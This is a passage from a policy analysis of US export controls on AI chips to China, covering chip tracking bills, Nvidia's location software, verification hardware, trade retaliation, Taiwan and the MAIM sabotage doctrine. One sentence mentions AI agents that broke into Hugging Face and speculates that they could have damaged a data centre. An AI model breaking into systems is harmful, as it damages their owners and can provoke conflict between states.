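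Commerce could require companies to report signs of tampering and any chips the mechanism fails to account for. The committee's March version made this reporting compulsory, but the June text made it optional. Commerce could also choose to keep a register of every exported chip, with its location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States, and Commerce could waive them if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily.

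In return, sellers might get looser export rules. The bill would require Commerce to report on whether to relax the rules for some countries if the chips they buy carry a security mechanism. If the rules were relaxed, tracking would replace part of the ban instead of reinforcing it. This version of the policy is the most likely to appeal to advocates of restraint.

The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts the extra work at ten full-time staff and $12 million up to 2031. Ten people could not follow up on many chips that stop reporting, so sellers would have to do most of the checking.

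Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the committee's version because it calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A data centre that knows when an auditor is coming can borrow chips to replace the ones it has sold. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If the bill becomes law this month, Commerce has until December 2027 to impose the first mechanisms and perhaps until the end of 2030 to impose stronger ones.

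Its chances are good. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the defence bill included it in November, alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Support grew after an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive whose former employer the US is investigating for smuggling chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that the last senator whose consent the bills needed approved them for the final package on 3 December, and that the bills had changed little. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

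### Beijing's accusation against the H20

Chinese officials complained about chip tracking long before any American law required it. At the end of July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, China's cyber regulator summoned the company over "serious security issues". Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely.

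The quoted statement includes no expert names or technical findings. It may have grown out of the Chip Security Act, a bill Huizenga had introduced in May that proposed location checks for chips, which were not yet required.

Nvidia replied in English and Chinese with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denying that its chips contained any of the three and arguing that they never should. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company was also addressing American policymakers. Nvidia compared a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, and warned that hackers would try to seize it.

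The main precedent Nvidia cited was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip scrambled messages, but the government could obtain a spare key to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the existence of the spare keys alone made people distrust it. Nvidia contrasted such hardware with optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature for finding a lost phone.

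Neither the accusation, as Schneier quotes it, nor Nvidia's denial included evidence that outsiders could check. The claim that the chips could be tracked was more plausible than the claim that they could be shut down remotely. A chip with a secret key and a network connection can support location checks once its owner installs suitable software. Remote shutdown would require hidden access to the chip, and the regulator offered no sign of any. Nvidia's reply focused on shutdown and hardly discussed location.

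### Nvidia's software and the customers behind the chips

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, of the kind it had defended that summer, and repeated that its chips had no tracking hardware. A program on the owner's server sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud service. The service estimates a chip's location from those measurements and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It can detect a chip in a forbidden region but cannot switch it off, according to TechSpot.

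On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence service compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The requirement is part of a wider compliance drive that also includes visits to customers' sites after delivery (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a per cent of the world's advanced AI chips by Epoch AI's count, though many of the others are in the United States or come from other makers. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

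The announcement weakened the industry's claim that tracking might not work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster sponsors the bill and has no written confirmation, but two weeks later Nvidia ordered customers to use software that does much of what he described.

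Some customers seem willing to install the software. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to do so if that helped its customers get approval. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. Buyers who want more chips have a reason to cooperate that a government hiding chips from treaty inspectors would lack.

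A chip's location doesn't show who is renting it. The November rule on remote access is meant to fill that gap with record-keeping. BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including checks for Chinese ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn buyers that any later rental to Chinese companies above the limit will require a licence. These records could also help treaty inspectors, but they are scattered among private companies and available only to the American government.

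### A device that both sides could trust

Mutual inspection needs a device that neither side could use to attack or spy on the other. The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, based on an idea by David "davidad" Dalrymple. It expands on the secure processor sealed in beside an AI chip. This "guarantee processor" lets others verify claims about the chip's use, for example that it took no part in a training run above a limit, without revealing the model or the data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends open-source designs because rival states may have no inspector whom they all trust with their AI programmes.

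For verification, the enclosure does not need to resist every attack as long as tampering leaves a mark. Inspectors can check a random sample, as they can for false entries in a computing log. If a government has opened one device in a hundred, inspectors who examine 300 will very probably find a damaged seal. Preventing a forbidden training run is harder, because finding a broken seal a month later would not undo the training.

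A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) could be used for either export policing or mutual inspection. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), its guarantee processor could report on the chip and optionally enforce rules on it, but engineers must still solve several technical problems before the devices are secure and effective enough.

Scher and Thiergart envisage an international authority that could update the devices remotely, because the rules will have to change as AI does. But whoever controls the updates might be able to turn a device that only reports into one that blocks. Requiring both governments to approve each update would reduce this danger, though it would also let either side veto a necessary repair.

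The table compares this design with the American ones. The entries on keys are partly inferred, because the Chip Security Act does not settle who would hold them.

| Design | Who holds the keys | Who can read the data | Whether it can disable the chip | Whether the other side can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit under the Chip Security Act | No keys needed | Auditors and Commerce | No | It can watch audits on its own soil |
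| Location signal under the Act | Probably the chip's designer | Whoever runs the server, and Commerce on request | The bill does not require this or clearly ban it | The bill gives it no right to |
| Fleet Intelligence | Probably Nvidia | The owner and Nvidia, with BIS able to check locations in audits | No, according to Nvidia | It can read the program on the server, but Nvidia runs the cloud service |
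| FlexHEG | Undecided, perhaps both sides or an international body | Inspectors see the verified claim, not the model or data | Optional, and one version destroys a chip if somebody tampers with it | Yes, the design would be open |

The American designs give China little assurance about its data. Nvidia's program is open source, so a Chinese engineer could see what it sends. But it reports, among other things, how busy the chips are and how their connections are working, and inspectors could use similar data to recognise a training run. A Chinese developer would therefore be showing an American company when it was training a large model.

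Whether the bill allows chips to be disabled depends on its wording. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill from the safety camp, maintains that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June text is weaker. It provides that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a set area, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. It is unclear whether those powers could support a kill switch, but officials in Beijing are unlikely to assume that they could not.

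Even an open design would need trustworthy manufacturing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreeing on a standard design, establishing trust in an existing design, developing a new design together, and using redundant devices so that a cheater would have to defeat more than one device. Governments would also have to oversee production and deal with the millions of AI chips that have no such device.

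### Whether policing spoils inspection or prepares for it

Advocates of restraint have good reason to worry that unilateral tracking could make a later agreement harder to reach. If Washington first uses location checks to keep chips away from Chinese companies, Chinese officials may see any monitored chip as an American instrument, even one that their own engineers helped to design. The H20 episode shows how readily they could make that case. Within three months of American suggestions that chips should report their location, Chinese officials were claiming that the chips already did.

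But the regulator made its accusation when no American law required tracking, so the lack of a requirement did not prevent it. Beijing also had a commercial motive, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Tracking may therefore add less to Chinese suspicion than the episode suggests. The effect of tracking alone is hard to isolate because the accusation combined location checks, which Congress was considering, with remote shutdown, which worries a government far more.

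The opposite argument is that export policing builds tools and records that a treaty would need. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, wants Commerce to be required to keep the register of exported chips because it could later help verify a treaty. Nearly all the verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a register, so the case for its usefulness doesn't depend on Rehman's authority.

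Officials operating the system would also learn how often compliant chips fail to respond, how long repairs take and how smugglers forge replies, all of which treaty designers can now only guess at. The June text requires Commerce to study how easily people could defeat each method and what it would cost to do so at scale. Commerce would have to report the results to committees of Congress in unclassified form, but could put the most revealing parts in a classified annex.

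Experience with tracking exported chips would carry over to a treaty, but even a complete American register could leave out most of the chips that the American and Chinese governments would want to count. The bill exempts chips in the United States, which has most of the world's high-end AI compute, and would do little about the chips that Huawei makes for use in China. China would presumably ask first about American data centres, and the bill would give Washington no records of them to share.

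The case for tracking as preparation for mutual inspection would be stronger if Washington ran the same checks on a few American data centres, published the error rates and banned kill switches. The domestic checks would have few drawbacks and would show what American companies were willing to accept. The ban would have a larger drawback, because it would remove one way to stop a stolen chip from working. But a treaty limited to verification does not need kill switches, and China would find it easier to accept a device that plainly lacks one.

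## Retaliation, Taiwan and the danger of attack

Washington sees location checks on chips as policing, but Beijing can see them as a weapon. Advocates of restraint think the same is true of chip controls as a whole, and that the two governments could end up in a war neither wanted. They are describing a security dilemma, in which one state takes steps for its own safety, a second state feels threatened by them, and the second state's response then alarms the first.

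### How a defensive control looks from Beijing

American officials describe the controls as protection. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, BIS said it wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business, while keeping sensitive computing power from uses that threaten national security. But the same H200 can recommend videos, search for new drugs or help design a weapon, so a government that keeps it from the Chinese army also keeps it from Chinese hospitals. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing the country's high-tech industries.

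China has answered with controls of its own. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, Beijing all but banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. The notice, reprinted in 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026), cites national security and China's non-proliferation duties, much as an American notice would. Beijing also threatens legal action against anyone, in any country, who passes the Chinese materials on to Americans, though it condemns American rules with similar reach as "long-arm jurisdiction".

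Each side's response can then confirm the other's fears. An American planner who loses a supply of gallium learns that depending on China is dangerous. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS issued its rule on remote access, President Trump was in Manila promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A Chinese planner could easily see those deals as preparation for a conflict, because they would weaken one of the few threats China can make against American industry.

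Triolo thinks AI makes this pattern more dangerous, because officials in both countries may believe that whoever reaches human-level AI first will gain a decisive advantage. In The Cairo Review he argues that who is actually ahead may matter less than whether Beijing or Washington believes the other is. The leading American companies keep their best models closed and work closely with their government, so a foreign government can only guess how close they are to human-level AI. Triolo expects neither country to let the other get there first without responding, and fears uncertainty could lead one to consider attacking data centres. He also warns that each government might steer computing power to its one or two strongest companies, which would make those companies targets. His 2025 article with Graylin, *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*, concludes that the race already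 has many losers.

This argument is hard to dismiss because it can hold even if nobody is foolish or aggressive. If it is right, new controls should provoke retaliation, and the retaliation should lead to tighter controls. If each side instead drops its measures in exchange for the other doing the same, the two governments are bargaining, and retaliation may be less dangerous than it looks.

### Autumn 2025: retaliation that worked

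On 29 September 2025 BIS issued its "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they owned at least half of. On 9 October China announced controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, and of the magnets themselves. Trump and Xi then met in South Korea and agreed a truce. China suspended its October controls, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). BIS suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

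The security dilemma describes the first ten days well but the rest badly, because China's response made Washington suspend one of its export controls. Beijing had found a way to make such controls harmful to the United States.

It is also unclear how much of China's response was to export controls, because the two countries were fighting over tariffs as well. Triolo lists China's rare earth restrictions among its retaliation for American controls, but China imposed the April 2025 restrictions two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs. After the October restrictions, Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff, and the truce lowered tariffs as well as suspending controls. The affiliates rule covered the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in any industry, so it wasn't specifically about AI chips either. The December 2024 episode is better evidence about chips, because China's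 ban came a day after the American chip controls and before Trump returned to office.

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force throughout the truce. Beijing seems to retaliate against new restrictions and tolerate old ones, at least for a while. If so, a steady ban is less provocative than a series of small tightenings, and American policy since 2022 looks more like the latter.

### November 2026: a threat held back

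The remote-access rule was a cleaner test, because it concerned AI chips and came during a tariff truce. On 17 November, the day after BIS issued the rule, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus and promised countermeasures if Washington should "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Xi gave Trump an unusually warm reception in Shenzhen, and China's account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

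China could then have retaliated by letting its suspension of the minerals ban end on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced it would buy 50 Boeing jets. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) found no evidence that these gestures were connected with Trump's successful campaign to bring Jensen Huang back as head of Nvidia, and said Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return. On 4 December, when reporters asked about Huang's testimony to Congress on smuggled chips, China's Foreign Ministry complained about turning trade into a security issue but announced no countermeasure, according to *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan*.

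Beijing does not seem to have seen the rule as the act of a unified, hostile government. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided. Xi also has his own reasons to want calm, with a Communist Party leadership congress due in 2027.

The American side of the exchange doesn't fit a spiral well either. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the rule to the scandal over Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. That scandal involved suspected smuggling to China but not Chinese retaliation.

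The extension gave Washington less than it might seem. It lasts two months, compared with a year for the previous suspension, and China's ban on selling such goods to American military users stayed in force throughout. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in World Journal's *對美出口關鍵礦產禁令 中宣布延長暫停期* (2026), says the suspension does not cover heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for the magnets in weapons. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and retains a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

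It is also too early to call the threat empty. Zhou said that China's response would depend on what the rule does to Chinese companies, and so far the rule has done little to them. Data centres already renting to them have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Institute for Progress had expected rented chips abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, so the loss could grow. The tariff truce ends on 10 January and the minerals suspension on 27 January. An American investigation into Chinese overcapacity may also lead to new tariffs around then, and if China does retaliate, it may again be hard to tell what it is retaliating against.

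Washington may not wait that long to go further. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said at the end of November that the government would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. Two days later Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, but his testimony did not establish which ones. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the bills before Congress as a way to stop presidents from trading controls away. BIS suspended the affiliates rule within six weeks of issuing it. A statute would be much harder to suspend, so the next round of retaliation might not end as quickly.

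Trade retaliation is still far from war. China's minerals ban was in force for about eleven months, and the two countries did not come close to fighting over it. Advocates of restraint base their warnings of war mainly on the danger to Taiwan and to data centres.

### Would chip controls make a war over Taiwan more likely?

The United States depends on Taiwan for its most advanced AI chips. Triolo argues that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing human-level AI with chips from TSMC, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider.

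How much such an attack would achieve depends on its timing. If a leading developer's computing power grows fivefold a year, four-fifths of what it will have a year from now will come from chips not yet installed. Cutting off Taiwan's output would badly damage a project that needed those chips. But a project three months from success would already have two-thirds of the computing power it would finish with, and losing TSMC might only delay it. Beijing would therefore have to attack early, when it would be least sure that the American project was going to succeed.

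Another argument is that the controls give China less reason to avoid a war over Taiwan. Fighting would probably stop TSMC's factories, which depend on foreign machines, materials and expertise. China has a reason to keep those factories running if it buys its best chips from them, but the controls restrict those purchases. American companies still depend on Taiwan, so a war would set back American AI more than Chinese AI. A Chinese government that was losing the AI race might even see that as an advantage.

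The opposing view is that access to chips never deterred Beijing from attacking Taiwan. The Communist government has claimed the island since 1949, decades before TSMC existed. Its decision to attack would depend on whether its forces could cross the strait, whether the United States would fight, and what sanctions would do to the Chinese economy. Losing AI chips would matter much less than any of these. Controls might help keep the peace if American officials are right that the chips would strengthen China's military.

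The controls have also cut China off from Taiwan less than the cost argument assumes. They apply to powerful AI chips, and Chinese companies can still buy many ordinary ones. American chips, mostly made in Taiwanese factories, still supply most of China's AI computing power, though the November rule may reduce that dependence. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the rule, but it names no companies and is weak evidence on its own.

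There is very little evidence for either side. Suppose the chance of a war over Taiwan were 1 per cent a year without chip controls and 2 per cent with them. The four years of peace since the first controls would then have been 96 per cent likely without the controls and 92 per cent likely with them. Even if the controls had doubled the risk of war, there would probably have been no war so far.

Past crises offer little evidence about how chips affect the danger of attack either. In August 2022 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. That was two months before the first chip controls, though two years after Washington had cut Huawei off from TSMC. The episode shows that Beijing will use force as a signal over Taiwan's political status, which was already clear, but it doesn't show how China's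 leaders weigh chips, which only their private discussions could settle.

The argument about dependence also applies to the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that America make high-end AI chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan cannot cut off its supply. But if needing TSMC gives Beijing a reason not to attack Taiwan, it also gives Washington a reason to defend the island, and American factories could weaken that reason.

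### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* is better known for its theory of attacks on data centres. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who had bought the "AI War" advertisement. The three nevertheless oppose an American crash programme for superintelligence because they expect that China would try to stop it.

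Their theory is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If a state racing for superintelligence loses control of the system, everybody is at risk, and if it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. Those rivals therefore have a strong motive to disable the project.

Rivals also have the means to attack, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, who argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished. Any state considering a race for a monopoly must therefore expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already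 in this position and need only recognise it.

The table lists their steps of sabotage from mildest to most violent. The last column is an inference about what the victim would notice.

| Step | Examples | What the victim would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | Probably nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | Faults that could be accidents |
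| Open cyberattack | Disabling cooling systems or nearby power plants, deleting code | An attack, though perhaps not who was behind it |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or the power plant that supplies it | An attack, and probably the attacker |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | A conflict between states |

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to publish such a ladder so nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They recommend building large data centres away from cities and developing better cyberweapons so nobody needs to use missiles. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope the fear of sabotage will encourage states to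 accept verification.

MAIM relies on chip security because a threat only deters people who fear its consequences. If terrorists or a small pariah state acquired many AI chips, the balance could fail, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location. They see China as one of the powers whose threats maintain the balance, not as one of the "rogue actors". Their theory is a reason to stop smuggling, but not to refuse China chips that go to known sites. It may even be a reason to prefer open sales, because a state can't credibly threaten a cluster it can't find.

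The main objection is that MAIM would make attacks on data centres more likely. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack to prevent a future danger. A missile launch is also much easier to recognise than a bid for superintelligence. Companies routinely begin large training runs for commercial models, and one that leads to superintelligence may look the same from outside. The attacker must act before the project is finished, so it has an incentive to strike early, on poor information.

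Governments that took the doctrine seriously would have to locate their rivals' data centres and prepare to break into them in peacetime. Chinese officials who found American spies in a laboratory could not easily tell whether the spies were monitoring the project or preparing to sabotage it. This would add a second security dilemma to the one over chips. Triolo treats the prospect of such attacks as a reason to stop racing, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope it can create a stable balance.

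Covert sabotage can also be hard to tell from an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which would help a saboteur avoid detection. But sabotage deters nobody if the victim blames it on bad luck, and a developer that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an accidental failure. AI agents could cause similar confusion. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July had damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might well have suspected an American attack.

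There is little public evidence that MAIM restrains anybody yet. Hendrycks and colleagues identify fully automated AI research as a route to a monopoly on power. Nobody has achieved it, but Amodei writes that AI has begun to help build its successors, and American companies have continued to enlarge their data centres. No government has openly threatened to disable those data centres. Chinese leaders may not believe that superintelligence is close, as Alexander suspects, or they may have chosen sabotage that outsiders cannot see.

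### Whether a close race would be safer

Supporters of chip controls can reply that a close race without controls also risks preventive attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to prevent its rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They also compare covert sabotage of AI with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. In all three cases the stronger side considered or carried out an attack on a target that was catching up. If that pattern holds for AI, keeping China well behind would make Washington less tempted to attack.

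The best-known counterexample is Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, four months after the United States cut off its oil. The comparison with chip controls is imperfect, because Japan was already at war in China and was burning through its oil reserves, while the chips China owns will keep working for years. But it shows that a weaker state may attack a stronger one when it expects its position to get worse. Advocates of restraint fear that Beijing could do the same, as do Katzke and Futerman in the safety camp.

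Which danger is greater depends on how much risk a government will accept before it attacks. Suppose each government has a threshold, and attacks once it thinks its rival's chance of gaining a decisive advantage is above it. In an even race, each would put the other's chance at 50 per cent. Suppose controls change the odds to 80 per cent for America and 20 per cent for China. If both thresholds are 60 per cent, the even race stays peaceful and the controls provoke China. If both are 40 per cent, both governments have a reason to attack in an even race, but only China has a reason to attack under the controls. Nobody knows either government's threshold, and a government may not know its own until it has to decide.

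Real export controls probably change the odds by much less than this, because even without the controls Chinese companies would spend far less on chips. If Beijing ever became frightened enough to consider attacking a data centre, it would probably be more because of what American companies had built than because of the chips Washington had refused to sell.

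## Whether controls build the Chinese chip industry

When the United States refuses to sell it chips, China usually responds by making more of its own. Many critics consider this the worst effect of the controls. If they are right, the controls are helping to build a Chinese chip industry that will eventually make the controls useless.

### The backfire claim

The United States can withhold chips from China because China cannot make enough good ones. According to the backfire claim, withholding them leads China to overcome that weakness. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which invests more as its sales grow. Each new American rule also strengthens the case for subsidies, so the Chinese government adds more. In time, Chinese chips become so good and plentiful that China no longer needs American ones.

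Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that Huawei might win foreign customers for its data-centre chips once they are nearly as good as American ones. It already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. The essay recommends letting Nvidia and AMD sell China chips that are highly capable but not their best. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, concedes that the controls have created friction for China but argues that they have also sped up its push for self-sufficiency. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, points to a phone Huawei released in 2023, whose 7-nanometre chip SMIC made without ASML's best machines. Rostoum concludes that the controls can delay China but cannot stop it.

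Jensen Huang made the same case to Congress on 1 December 2026. He warned that the controls give Huawei a protected home market from which it can expand abroad, and compared this to America's loss of leadership in 5G networks, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. Huang has an obvious interest in the matter. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he complained last year that a Chinese market worth $50 billion was closed to American companies.

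The claim that controls build the Chinese chip industry can mean that they caused China's drive for its own chips, that they sped up a drive already under way, or that loosening them now would slow it. A government deciding whether to sell chips today mainly needs to know whether the last is true. Even if controls sped up the industry in 2023, selling chips in 2027 might not slow it.

### Chinese policy before 2022

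The controls did not cause China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips. *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, a March 2026 Asia Society essay, dates the drive to 2014, eight years before the first American rule on AI chips. China set up a state chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and a second in 2019 with about 204 billion. The essay estimates that China has spent hundreds of billions of dollars since 2014 and lost billions to waste and fraud.

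A critic could answer that American pressure also began before 2022. The United States blocked an Intel sale in 2015, blacklisted Huawei five months before the 2019 fund, and cut the company off from TSMC in 2020. Losing TSMC probably changed Huawei's plans more than any later rule, because the company then needed a Chinese factory to make its best chips. But the first fund came before all of these measures.

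Triolo, the best-known analyst on the other side, is also affiliated with the Asia Society. According to the essay, which opposes his position, he wants to lift all controls on memory chips and redefine "advanced" chips so that the rules cover only the very best, which would more or less restore the situation before 2022. He could accept that China's chip drive began in 2014, before the controls, and still argue that they gave it urgency and customers.

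### What has grown since

China registered a third chip fund of 344 billion yuan in May 2024, according to *Intelligence Portal* (2026), an anonymous website that credits Reuters. That is 69 per cent more than the second fund, which was 47 per cent larger than the first. The increase between funds was larger after the controls, but three funds are too few to show why.

The shift of customers to Chinese chipmakers is clearer. Nvidia supplied about 90 per cent of China's AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI. Huawei now expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. JP Morgan expected Cambricon, a smaller rival of Huawei, to get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026, up from 25,000 to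 30,000 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. SMIC reported record revenue for the third quarter of 2026, ran its factories at 97.3 per cent of capacity and made 90.8 per cent of its sales in China, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*.

Not all of this growth comes from the controls. Nvidia has also grown very quickly without protection, because demand for AI has grown everywhere. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production, and sales figures can't establish much more than that. Chinese officials have also steered demand, recently telling data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers (Bresnick, *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, 2026).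 Still, companies that used to prefer Nvidia are paying Huawei billions of dollars, partly because of the controls. The controls have probably sped up the Chinese industry, but nobody has measured by how much.

Chinese chips have also improved. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* cites a bank study which found that Huawei's Ascend 910C comes close to Nvidia's H100 in computing power and trails it somewhat in memory speed. Chinese chips now compete seriously for inference but still fall short for training, although Zhipu has released a model that it trained on them.

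Estimates of how many AI chips China makes vary widely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in June 2025 that China could make 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The Wire China contrasts his figure with a report that SMIC would have made more than 700,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of the year. The two figures may count chips at different stages of production. JP Morgan's analysts estimate that turning a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints its chips, into complete chips takes about six months, and that packaging and assembly take two more. When production is growing, a count of chips entering production is therefore much higher than a count of finished ones.

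### Memory and machines

Bresnick estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, which he calculates will provide less than 1 per cent of the computing power that its American competitors produce. Epoch AI, in a September 2026 report on whether Huawei will catch up, estimates that the company will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia alone.

The main obstacle to Chinese AI chip production is now high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. SMIC can probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 with its most advanced methods (7 nanometres and below), and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of processors. But a processor without HBM is of little use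 for AI, and no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei has announced its own HBM but has not disclosed who makes it.

The shortage has raised prices. Since the American restrictions of December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have bought much of their HBM on a grey market at several times the normal price. In September, The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reported that Huawei had raised its quoted price for its most advanced chip, the Ascend 950DT, by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. The price of Cambricon's next chip had risen by 20 to 30 per cent.

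These price rises weaken the backfire claim in the short run. The controls on finished chips send customers to Huawei, but Huawei cannot get enough memory to serve them, so the extra demand raises its prices more than its output. The higher profits can pay for factories later, but until those open, Huawei would sell nearly everything it makes even if Nvidia were also selling in China.

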